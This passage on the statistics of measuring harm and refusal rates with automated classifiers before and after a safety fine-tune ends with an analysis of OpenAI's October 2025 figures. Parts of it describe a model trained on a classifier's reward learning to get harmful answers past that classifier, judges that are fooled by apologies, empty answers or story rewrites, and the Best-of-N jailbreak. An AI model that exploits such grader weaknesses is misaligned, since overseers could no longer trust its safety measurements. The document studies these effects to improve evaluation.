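On a set made up only of hard prompts, where the new model refuses 70%, the classifier's sensitivity has more than twice the weight of its false-positive rate in the measured refusal rate. Harm and refusal labels may also measure the same thing on such a set. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts. If a study counts every harmful prompt that the model did not refuse as a successful attack, it wrongly counts each refusal the classifier misses as harm. A fall in the classifier's sensitivity to refusals then biases the estimated change in refusals downward and the estimated change in harm upward by the same amount, so the fine-tune looks worse on both measures.

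## Whether classifier errors change with the model, and how human labels correct them

A classifier with constant error rates shrinks the estimated change in harm, but one whose error rates change can bias the estimate in either direction. A safety fine-tune changes how a model writes, so it can change the classifier's error rates even if the classifier stays the same.

### Why the error rates may change

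The table lists the main reasons classifier errors change with the model, and the sign each should give E, the spurious difference these changes add. When harm is rare, E usually has the same sign as the change in the false-positive rate.

| Reason | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Sign of E | Fine-tune looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New refusals restate the dangerous request | Little change | Rises | Positive | Worse |
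| New model complies partly, in cautious wording | Falls | Little change | Negative, but small | Better |
| Classifier also served as the training reward | Falls | Falls | Negative | Better |
| Classifier depends on the old model's outputs or internal states | Usually falls | Either | Either | Either |
| Developer adopts a stricter threshold or policy | Rises | Rises | Positive | Worse |
| Developer adopts a looser threshold or policy | Falls | Falls | Negative | Better |

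In the running example, the new model refuses 4.72% of prompts. If it restates requests when it refuses, and this leads the classifier to flag an extra 5 in every 100 refusals, the measured harm rate rises by 0.236 points, which cancels the measured improvement of 0.234 points. Cautious partial compliance matters less, because only 0.296% of the new model's responses are harmful. If it lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 64%, E would be −0.047 points.

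When the classifier that supplied the training reward also labels the logs, the fine-tuned model looks safer than it is. Reinforcement learning rewards every answer that the classifier scores as safe, including harmful ones that it misses. It also penalises harmless answers that the classifier flags, so the model produces fewer of them. As a result, the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate both fall. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models used as reward models often accepted answers with almost no content.

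Attacks provide more detailed evidence, although they optimise in the opposite direction from a safety fine-tune. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to thousands of variations of a prompt and keeps the response that a classifier rates as most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack tested, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms, because most of the responses it had selected were harmless ones flagged by mistake. A safety fine-tune selects for unflagged responses, so the mistakes it collects would be harmful responses that the classifier missed.

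Labelling the logs with a different classifier from the one used in training should help, but classifiers share weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a classifier was usually wrong on responses that all the others had mislabelled.

### Tests on rewritten responses

Researchers usually call a language model that grades responses a judge. They can test whether a judge reacts to style by rewriting responses without changing the content, so that any change in the verdict is a mistake.

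Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of which human raters had labeled harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four open safety judges performed when the responses were rewritten as stories.

| Judge | Sensitivity, original → story | False-positive rate, original → story | Sign of E if harm is rare |
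|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | Negative |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | Negative |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | Negative |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | Positive |

The same change of style would make a fine-tune look better under three of the judges and worse under Llama Guard 3, so knowing how the new model writes is not enough to predict the sign of E. But the sample had only 50 harmless responses, so Llama Guard 3's increase from 12% to 18% amounts to three responses. These false-positive rates also come from a safety benchmark and would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic.

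Apologies have a more consistent effect. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested which of two responses 11 judges rated safer when the responses differed only in an opening apology. Nine judges preferred the apologetic version, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the version without the apology. In a more realistic comparison between two models, adding an apology to every response from one of them changed its win rate by up to 15 points. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and because they chose between pairs, the results don't translate into error rates. But they suggest that a model that learns to apologise more will look safer to most judges, even if the rest of its responses are no safer.

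Newer judges seem more robust, with exceptions. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies, which had little effect on most of the eight judges tested. But when a short refusal preceded a harmful answer, GPT-4o-mini missed roughly a fifth of the harms it had previously caught. A different grading prompt for the same model cut that share to about a tenth of its size, so a developer who rewords the grading instructions around a release could change the error rates considerably. Some additions made judges stricter. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught more of the harmful replies when a moralising sentence followed them, so cautious wording doesn't always hide partial compliance.

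Zhou and colleagues also added a preamble naming harmful topics to refusals, which makes them similar to refusals that restate the request. Language-model judges newly flagged about 0.5% to 2% of these refusals. Much of this could be noise, since the judges' verdicts also changed at similar rates when they graded the same reply twice. If the effect is real, newly flagging 2% of the refusals in the running example would add 0.09 points to the measured harm rate and hide about 40% of the measured improvement.

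### Tests on different models

Judges also perform differently on responses from different models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under attack. On unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's, in samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. People had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals, so these figures are not the error rates a developer would see across all traffic.

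Response length may explain some of these differences. Chouldechova and colleagues point to evidence that measured attack success falls as responses get longer and consider judge error a plausible cause. They add that jailbreaking studies rarely report judge performance separately for each model.

Refusal labels have the same problem. Kireyev labelled refusals mainly with GPT-5.4-mini, then repeated the labelling with WildGuard. Their labels matched on 89% of first responses overall, but WildGuard relabelled 82% of GPT-4o-mini's refusals in general WildChat traffic as compliance. Kireyev suggests that GPT-4o-mini often gives soft refusals, which decline part of a request but offer something else.

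This disagreement can reverse a comparison between models. Among risky prompts in general traffic, the main labels give a refusal rate of about 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for GPT-4o, while WildGuard's labels give about 5% and 13%. If a developer replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, refusals would rise by about 4 percentage points under the main labels and fall by about 8 under WildGuard's. The two models' users sent different prompts, but both judges labelled the same responses, so the reversal must come from the judges.

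Kireyev also calculated how much labelling error would overturn the main results, which concern whether users continue after a refusal. To overturn the seven clear effects, between 24% and 51% of the labelled refusals would have to be mislabelled answers, and every user who got one of those answers would have to have sent no further messages. These thresholds were two to eight times the share that WildGuard relabelled, but they came from a formula that held part of the estimate fixed. When Kireyev flipped labels and reran the whole analysis for two of the seven effects, one threshold fell from 28.9% to 24.5% and the other from 31.5% to 17.6%. Analysts who calculate such thresholds should also rerun the whole analysis with flipped labels, because a shortcut can overstate how much label error a result can survive.

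None of these studies compared the same model before and after a safety fine-tune. A fine-tune may change a model's style less than replacing the model does, but even a small rise in the false-positive rate can hide an improvement.

### Classifiers that read internal states

Some classifiers use embeddings from a language model instead of the response's text, and an update to that model changes the embeddings. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, then added artificial noise to imitate an update. Without noise, a classifier had an 85% chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A small amount of noise cut that chance to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer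 who monitored confidence would get little warning.

At that point J is about zero, and the logs contain almost no information about harm. The sign of E then depends on how often the broken classifier flags harmless responses.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently. Their random noise may also be larger than they report, because their formula applies it separately to each of roughly 900 dimensions. At the setting of 0.02, that would rotate an embedding by about 30 degrees, not 1. The experiment is a good reason to retest such a classifier after every update, but it doesn't show that an ordinary fine-tune would break one.

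### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If people label some of the responses, an analyst can estimate the classifier's error rates and correct for them. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (measured rate − fp) / (se − fp)

The denominator is J, which is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 in the running example, where sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The measured rates were 1.468% before the release and 1.234% after it. The formula gives (1.468 − 1) / 0.79 = 0.592% and (1.234 − 1) / 0.79 = 0.296%, which are the true rates.

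Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the harm rate differs between the labelled sample and the traffic, as long as the classifier's error rates are the same in both. Reusing a sample labelled before the release can therefore mislead if the new model changes those error rates. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.3% with the new model, so that the measured rate after the release is 1.533%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (1.533 − 1) / 0.79 = 0.675%. Harm then appears to have risen by 0.083 points when it fell by 0.296. The correction makes the estimate worse, since the apparent rise without it would have been 0.065 points.

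In general, reusing the old calibration gives

estimated change = true change + E / J₀

where J₀ is the value of J before the release. The correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies E. With a J of 0.79 the magnification is modest, but with a J of 0.2 it is fivefold. A separate sample from after the release would have revealed the new false-positive rate, and (1.533 − 1.3) / 0.787 gives the correct 0.296%.

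*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared calibration can fail with real judges. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference estimated with each of two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge (points) | Gemma 4 31B as judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
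| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |

The shared calibration gave the wrong sign, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but Mistral Large's interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

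Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. For rare harms, analysts should also report the change in the false-positive rate, because that rate can shift while J stays the same. If a stricter threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate by 0.3 points, J doesn't change, but the measured harm rate rises by 0.3 points. Fiedler's mathematics example shows that finding no clear difference in J isn't enough. The interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

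### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and the false-positive rate. People label a random sample of responses from the period, and the analyst subtracts the classifier's average error in that sample from the measured rate in the full logs:

estimate = measured rate in the logs − average of (classifier's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose again that the false-positive rate is 1.3% after the release, and that people label 10,000 responses. On average, the classifier flags about 153 of them and people find about 30 harmful, so the classifier's rate is 1.23 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from the flagged rate of 1.533% gives about 0.30%. The sample must come from the same period as the logs, because the classifier's average error depends on the harm rate as well as on its error rates. A sample from before the release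 would therefore give the wrong correction even if the error rates had stayed constant.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the classifier's contribution by a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the classifier is uninformative, the number approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ recovered the correct sign with both judges, although its estimates of about +14 points were too high.

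*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For rare harms, both can be less precise than using the human labels alone. The next table applies the variance formulas to the running example after the release, where the true harm rate is 0.296% and the false-positive rate is 1%. It assumes 10,000 human labels and logs so large that they add no chance error.

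| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.129 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.102 |
| Human labels alone | 0.054 |
| PPI++ | 0.050 |
| Label 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged responses | 0.030 |

False alarms outnumber truly harmful responses by more than three to one here, so they add more noise than the classifier's correct labels remove. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, on a benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one from human labels alone.

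In the last row, the analyst uses the classifier to choose which responses people label. The analyst estimates the harmful share separately among flagged and unflagged responses, then weights each estimate by that group's share of the logs. This nearly halves the standard error compared with labeling the same number of responses chosen at random. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler version, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. That removes false alarms but leaves out missed harms, so a fall in the classifier's sensitivity would still make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is.

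### How many labels it takes

Suppose an analyst wants to rule out a 0.3-point change in a false-positive rate of about 1%. With m random harmless responses from each period, the 95% margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / m)

This falls below 0.003 when m is about 8,500. Even then, the interval excludes a 0.3-point change only if the two samples happen to give nearly equal rates. The analyst needs about 23,000 labels per period to have an 80% chance of ruling out a change that large when nothing has changed.

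An analyst can estimate the false-positive rate with far fewer human labels by having people read only a random sample of flagged responses. Every false positive is a flagged response, and the analyst already knows from the logs what share of responses the classifier flagged. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate is almost exactly that share multiplied by the proportion of flagged responses that are harmless. In the running example, about 30 flagged responses from each period give the same margin of error as 8,500 drawn at random from all responses, and about 85 replace the 23,000. These figures assume very large logs and independent responses. The analyst would need more labels if a few users sent many of the flagged prompts.

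Ruling out a fall as small as the 0.06 points that would cancel the usual shrinkage takes 25 times as many labels, or roughly 750 to 2,100 flagged responses per period.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed harms are among the unflagged responses. After the release in the running example, only about one unflagged response in 1,700 is harmful. If the true rate were the 5.6 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for self-harm, finding 100 harmful responses by random sampling would take about 1.8 million labels, and the resulting estimate of sensitivity would be accurate only to within about 8 percentage points. By contrast, the GPT-5 sample of about 200,000 conversations would contain about 11 flagged responses, which one person could check in an afternoon.

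Developers could instead measure the classifier's sensitivity on test prompts that often draw harmful responses, as long as they collect new responses from both models. But models may write differently under test prompts than in ordinary conversations, so the classifier may miss a different share of harmful responses.

### When the classifier catches very little

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on a company's food-ordering chatbot. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found by reading the transcripts. In another it caught none of 23 defects, and across batches it caught about 18% of recurring problems. The problems were mostly ordering mistakes, not safety failures, and software that favoured difficult cases generated the test conversations. The figures also count recurring problems instead of individual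 responses, so they are only a rough guide to sensitivity.

If sensitivity were really 20% and a check flagged 10% of conversations with no false alarms, 50% of conversations would be defective. If the check still flagged 10% overall but had flagged 5% of the sound conversations, the figure would be 33%. Small uncertainty about the false-positive rate therefore produces large uncertainty about the true defect rate. If the check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, however many conversations are defective.

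Most of these misses came from how the company had set up the system. In 220 conversations, the underlying judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. If the company had connected the judge to the check on the day of an update, the measured failure rate could have jumped from 0% to 57% without any change in the chatbot. An analyst can remove this kind of error by running one fixed version of the whole labelling system on the logs from before and after the update. That wouldn't remove errors caused by the new model's style, so human labels are still necessary.

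### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, supposing that raters either agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule. For rare harms, even careful raters may not be accurate enough. If they wrongly label 0.3% of harmless responses as harmful, the new model in the running example will appear to have twice its true harm rate.

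In the food-ordering study, Zhang and colleagues had two raters independently label the same 80 conversations. The raters agreed on 90% of the conversations, but the first found 15 defects and the second found 9. Most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If the first rater had labelled the conversations from before a release and the second those from after it, defects could have appeared to fall by 40% with no change in the chatbot. Each rater should therefore label responses from both periods, in random order and without seeing the dates.

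Constant human error then shrinks the estimated change, just as constant classifier error does. But raters may also respond to style. Eiras and colleagues found near-perfect agreement after rewriting responses, which is encouraging, but the set was small and the original raters had already voted on it. Borderline answers are harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if it gives some relevant information with heavy caveats, but not if it appears to engage while avoiding direct compliance. A safety fine-tune may move many responses close to the boundary between the two. If raters give the new model's caveats more credit than the policy allows, their labels will make the fine-tune look better than it is, and correcting the classifier to match those labels will preserve the error.

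## Which way the total bias points

Traffic shifts and classifier mistakes usually affect the same comparison. Arah bounds the bias from an unmeasured variable by assuming that nothing else biases the estimate. Corrections for classifier error recover the change in true harm, but some of that change may come from a change in prompts rather than from the update. An analyst has to consider both errors together to tell whether a measured improvement is too large or too small.

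### Combining the two errors

The change in true harm in the logs is τ + B, the fixed-prompt effect plus the traffic-shift bias. The classifier multiplies this change by J₀, its value of J before the release, and adds the spurious difference E. If D is the expected difference in the measured harm rate, then

D = J₀·(τ + B) + E

Subtracting τ from both sides gives the total bias:

total bias = D − τ = J₀·B + E − (1 − J₀)·τ

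The classifier shrinks the traffic-shift bias because it labels responses to prompts that have already changed. It does not shrink E. The last term, the shrinkage of the effect itself, is the only one that depends on τ. It is positive if the fine-tune reduced harm and negative if the fine-tune increased harm.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) proves the same formula without B for successive versions of an AI agent that attempt identical tasks. There, the measured difference can have the wrong sign only if E is larger in magnitude than J₀·τ. When traffic also shifts, J₀·B + E must be larger in magnitude than J₀·τ. Less error is needed to reverse the sign of a smaller true effect, so comparisons between two similar models are the easiest to reverse.

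### When the measured change is a lower bound

Suppose that measured harm fell, so D is negative. Suppose also that neither B nor E is negative and that J₀ is positive. Solving the formula for τ gives

τ = (D − E)/J₀ − B

Removing E and B from the right-hand side can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so

τ ≤ D/J₀

Since J₀ is positive and at most 1, dividing the negative number D by J₀ cannot bring it closer to zero. Therefore τ ≤ D/J₀ ≤ D < 0. The fine-tune reduced harm by at least as much as the measured fall, so the total bias, D − τ, is zero or positive.

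This proof assumes nothing about whether the fine-tune worked. The sign of the shrinkage term is unknown at first, but when B and E can only have raised the estimate, a measured fall means that τ is negative. The analyst doesn't need to know J₀ either, only to be confident that the classifier flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. If J₀ is known, D/J₀ is a tighter bound.

Suppose instead that measured harm rises and neither B nor E is positive. The same steps with the inequalities reversed give τ ≥ D/J₀ ≥ D > 0, so the fine-tune increased harm by at least the measured rise.

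The table covers every combination, with J₀ positive throughout. "Undetermined" means that you can't tell from the signs alone whether the measured change is too large or too small.

| Measured harm | B | E | What follows for the true effect | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Harm fell by at least the measured amount | Too small, or exact |
| Fell | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Harm fell by at most D/J₀ in size, and may have risen | Undetermined |
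| Fell | Opposite sign to E | Opposite sign to B | Nothing | Undetermined |
| Rose | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Harm rose by at least the measured amount | Too small, or exact |
| Rose | Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Harm rose by at most D/J₀, and may have fallen | Undetermined |
| Rose | Opposite sign to E | Opposite sign to B | Nothing | Undetermined |

The two "at most" results require a value for J₀, because the classifier may have shrunk the change by an unknown amount. When B and E have opposite signs, an analyst can still get a lower bound by showing that the helpful one outweighs the other, since the proof only requires J₀·B + E to be zero or positive for a fall, or zero or negative for a rise.

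The rule also covers the percentage falls that developers like to report. On the earlier traffic, the true relative fall is the size of τ divided by p₀, the true harm rate before the release. By the inequality above, this is at least the size of D divided by J₀·p₀. The measured relative fall is the size of D divided by the measured rate, fp₀ + J₀·p₀, which is at least J₀·p₀. So the measured relative fall can't exceed the true one.

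D is an expected difference, so the estimate from a single sample may differ from it by chance. An analyst should therefore take the bound from the end of the confidence interval nearer to zero rather than from the estimate itself.

B must be the traffic-shift bias for the effect the analyst wants to estimate. In the earlier example where refusals more than offset a newly popular trick, B is positive for the total deployment effect and negative for the fixed-prompt effect on the old traffic. With the running example's classifier (J = 0.79) and no change in its errors, the measured fall is 0.273 points, which is a lower bound on the 0.541-point reduction in harm from deploying the model. The rule does not guarantee that the measured fall is also below the fixed-prompt reduction, although here it is (0.296 points).

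### Worked cases with constant classifier error

If the classifier's error rates stay constant, E is zero and whether the rule applies depends on the sign of B. In every row of the next table, the true effect on the old traffic is −0.296 points and the hard share starts at 4%. The classifier's false-positive rate is 1%, and its sensitivity is 80% where J is 0.79 and 71% where J is 0.70. The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.

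| Hard share after | J | Measured before | Measured after | Difference (points) | Total bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.79 | 1.468% | 1.389% | −0.079 | +0.217 |
| 2% | 0.79 | 1.468% | 1.156% | −0.311 | −0.015 |
| 2% | 0.70 | 1.414% | 1.139% | −0.276 | +0.020 |

If the hard share doubles to 8%, B is +0.196 points. An analyst who knows only that traffic got no easier and that the classifier's errors didn't change can correctly conclude that the fine-tune reduced harm by at least 0.079 points, though the real reduction is almost four times as large. Knowing that J is 0.79 raises the bound to 0.100 points. With a million labelled responses in each period, the 95% interval for the difference ends at about −0.046, so the analyst could safely claim a fall of at least 0.046 points. With only 10,000, the interval would include zero, and the analyst couldn't claim any fall.

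If the hard share drops to 2%, B is −0.098 points and opposes the shrinkage. The traffic shift is slightly stronger at J = 0.79, so the measured fall is too large, but at J = 0.70 the shrinkage is stronger and the measured fall is too small. The two cancel when J is about 0.75, but nobody could find that value without already knowing τ.

Such cancellation also occurs with real judges. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a judge underestimated the accuracy of two models by about the same amount, so the estimated difference between them was very accurate, though Fiedler notes that this was luck.

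Because the two biases partly cancel, correcting only one can increase the error. With the hard share at 2% and J = 0.79, the raw estimate is wrong by only 0.015 points. Correcting it for classifier error alone gives −0.394, which is wrong by 0.098, more than six times the raw error. Reweighting the prompts to the old mix without correcting the labels gives −0.234, which is wrong by 0.062. Making both corrections gives the correct value, −0.296.

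Epidemiologists have found the same problem. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, simulated a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma with confounding, selection and mismeasurement. The uncorrected estimate differed from the true effect by an average of 53% on a logarithmic scale. Correcting only for the unmeasured confounder left the error at 53%, and correcting only for mistakes in recording who was breastfed increased it to 60%. Correcting for all the biases together reduced it to 5%. The joint correction used the true values for the strength of each bias, which a real analyst would have to estimate or guess.

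### When the classifier's errors change as well

Keeping the prompts identical makes B zero, but E can still distort the comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then followed up in different ways. Across 300 matched pairs of model and question, unsupported claims were 9.3 percentage points more common, as measured by an automatic scorer, when the user sounded certain than when the user neutrally asked the model to reconsider. The difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, when a language model was used as the reference rater. The scorer therefore overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

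Constant errors would have shrunk the difference, so if the reference rater was right, E must have been positive and larger than the shrinkage. A measured rise with a positive E is one of the undetermined cases. The scorer's overall performance did not reveal the problem. In a separate sample of 288 responses, it scored 0.916 out of 1 on F₁, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity. The other two comparisons on matched pairs had the same signs under both sets of labels.

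Li's evidence comes from upgrades of coding agents, which are closer to a before-and-after comparison of models. Three judges each assessed 20 pairs of agent versions on the same 250 software problems, and Li checked their verdicts against the results of running the code. In 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations, the judge's errors changed detectably between versions. In eight, the judge's labels showed a clear improvement but the test results did not. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

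Judges also accepted failed solutions more often when they came from more capable agents. A judge that misses more of the new version's failures has lost sensitivity, which makes E negative and makes the upgrade look better than it is. If harm classifiers behave the same way, the condition that E is not negative will often fail for safety updates. However, harmful responses are rare, while coding agents fail often, so a loss of sensitivity would affect E much less for safety updates.

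B and E can also be linked. When a classifier makes more false positives on hard prompts, harder traffic raises both B and E, and easier traffic lowers both. This makes the rule's conditions more likely to hold, but it may also remove the measured fall that the rule requires. The earlier classifier has false-positive rates of 0.6% on easy prompts and 12% on hard ones. If the hard share doubles to 8%, the measured rate rises from 1.480% to 1.857%, even though the fine-tune halved harm on every prompt. Both B and E are positive, but the analyst can conclude only that the fine-tune didn't raise harm by more than about 0.48 points.

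### Refusal rates

The rule has the same form for refusals, but safety training usually raises them. An analyst can treat a measured rise in refusals as a lower bound only if B and E are zero or negative. If the model refuses hard prompts more often than easy ones, traffic must not have become harder, which is the opposite of the requirement for a fall in harm.

In the running example, the fine-tune raises the true refusal rate on the old traffic by 1.76 points. The results below are for a refusal classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate (J = 0.88).

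| Hard share after | Measured change in refusals (points) | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | +3.94 | Refusals rose by at most 4.48 points |
| 2% | +0.35 | Refusals rose by at least 0.35 points |

Harder traffic therefore gives a lower bound on the benefit of the fine-tune and an upper bound on the refusals it adds, although the upper bound requires a value for J. A developer deciding whether to keep an update may find both bounds useful, since the update is at least as good as they suggest. Easier traffic gives an upper bound on the benefit and a lower bound on the added refusals, and these are more useful to a critic of the update.

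Disguised requests are an exception, because growth in them can make B positive for harm and negative for refusals. Both measured changes could then be lower bounds, provided that E has the same sign as B in each case. For refusals, E is negative if the classifier misses the new model's softer refusals.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations, published on 27 October 2025, is a rare public case of a developer measuring a safety update in production traffic. OpenAI estimated falls, relative to the GPT-5 version of 15 August, of 65% for psychosis, mania and other mental health emergencies, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance.

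These percentages would be lower bounds if the rule's conditions held, which depends partly on OpenAI's message router. The router changed twice between the baseline and the report. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It was testing this by 28 September, according to the statement that Willison reposted. On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that sensitive conversations would go to the newly retrained GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or automatic switching.

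The sign of B therefore depends on which logs OpenAI counted. If it counted only GPT-5 Instant's, the October traffic was probably harder, because it included distressed users rerouted from other models. B would then be positive, and the figures would tend to understate the improvement. If OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's traffic, rerouting changed which model answered the prompts but not the prompts themselves, so some of the fall would come from moving people off older models.

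When the target is the effect of the fine-tune, any harm that other safeguards prevent acts like a negative B, although the formula has no separate term for them. Crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks could both contribute. Reminders might also end some long sessions early, which could matter because OpenAI reported that its models had been less reliable in long conversations. The 65% fall for self-harm covers the safeguards and the retrained model together, so it doesn't estimate the effect of the fine-tune alone.

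E may have been negative, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. It wrote these detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define good and bad responses in each area. E would probably be negative if one grader both supplied the training reward and labelled the logs. OpenAI hasn't said whether the same grader did both jobs, or whether one version of the grader labelled both the August and October traffic. It warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools evolve.

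A footnote in the report offers a partial test. In it, OpenAI says it has to trade off precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) against recall (another name for sensitivity). It tolerates some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease so rare that even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If E is not negative, the measured rate can't drop below the earlier false-positive rate, even if the new model never fails. The measured relative fall therefore can't exceed the classifier's earlier precision. If OpenAI calculated its figures from raw flags, precision in August below 65% for mental health and self-harm, or below about 80% for emotional reliance, would show that E was negative. In the footnote's comparison, precision is below 50%. But the comparison may describe only how OpenAI finds sensitive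 conversations, not how it grades the responses in them, and the company gives no values for precision or recall.

The table sets out what OpenAI has disclosed about each term and what an outsider would still need.

| Term | Disclosed | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| B | The August baseline, the other safeguards, and a warning that users' behaviour may change | The models, users and weeks behind each rate, and how often the August model would have failed on October's conversations |
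| E | The use of the same taxonomies for training and measurement, and a warning that measurement tools evolve | Whether one grader and one taxonomy labelled both periods, and the grader's error rates on each model |
| J₀ | Some false positives, and 71–77% agreement between clinicians | The grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate on August traffic |

The rule only requires J₀ to be positive, and it very probably was. The clinicians' agreement rate compares experts with one another rather than with the automated grader, so it doesn't measure J₀, but it does suggest how noisy the human standard is. If clinicians erred independently, and equally often on good and bad responses, 71% to 77% agreement would imply a J of about 0.65 to 0.73 for a single clinician. A grader that OpenAI validated against such labels could look worse than it is, or could have learned the clinicians' errors.

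The same clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired responses for mental health (677 responses), 52% fewer for self-harm (630) and 42% fewer for emotional reliance (507). Subtracting these figures from the production estimates does not measure bias, because the two sets of figures differ in the older model, the conversations and the graders. Any one of these differences could produce the gap, so an unbiased estimate from production traffic could still be 65%.

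The clinicians' results and OpenAI's automated tests are more useful as evidence about the sign of τ. OpenAI says it ran its new mental health and emotional reliance tests on the August model retrospectively, so both models faced the same prompts and B was zero. Failure rates on these tests fell so far that a true improvement on hard conversations is very likely. If the improvement extends to real traffic, the shrinkage term is positive and makes the production figures too small. The total bias could still point either way, because J₀·B + E may be negative and larger in magnitude.

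One can also ask how strong the errors would need to be to produce the entire fall. In *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) derive a limit on the combined bias in a ratio of two rates. The limit is one factor for confounding multiplied by another for misclassification, so two modest biases can together have a large effect. They caution that the approach may be hard to extend to differences, because bounds on differences are more often uninformative.

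By their formula, an ineffective fine-tune could show a 65% fall only if the errors were substantial. If the errors were all equally strong, some kind of prompt would have to be at least 2.1 times as common before the update as after it, and failure rates would have to differ between kinds of prompt by the same factor. The classifier's sensitivity or false-positive rate would have to be 2.1 times as high before the update as after it. If any of these differences were smaller, at least one of the others would have to be larger. For an 80% fall, the factor is 2.9.

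The assumption of equal strength may be wrong here, because some kinds of prompt can be much riskier than others. If hard prompts are 50 times as risky as easy ones, as in the running example, a traffic shift alone could explain a 65% fall only if hard prompts had been at least three times as common before the update as after it. Ordinary drift over seven weeks seems unlikely to cause such a large shift, but a router could if it moved most of the hard conversations out of the logs that OpenAI counted.

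Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and for not committing to regular updates of the figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) did include some further production results, which were early measurements from live tests before launch. These suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence, but still better than the August model. That is consistent with a real improvement in October, though OpenAI gave no rates.

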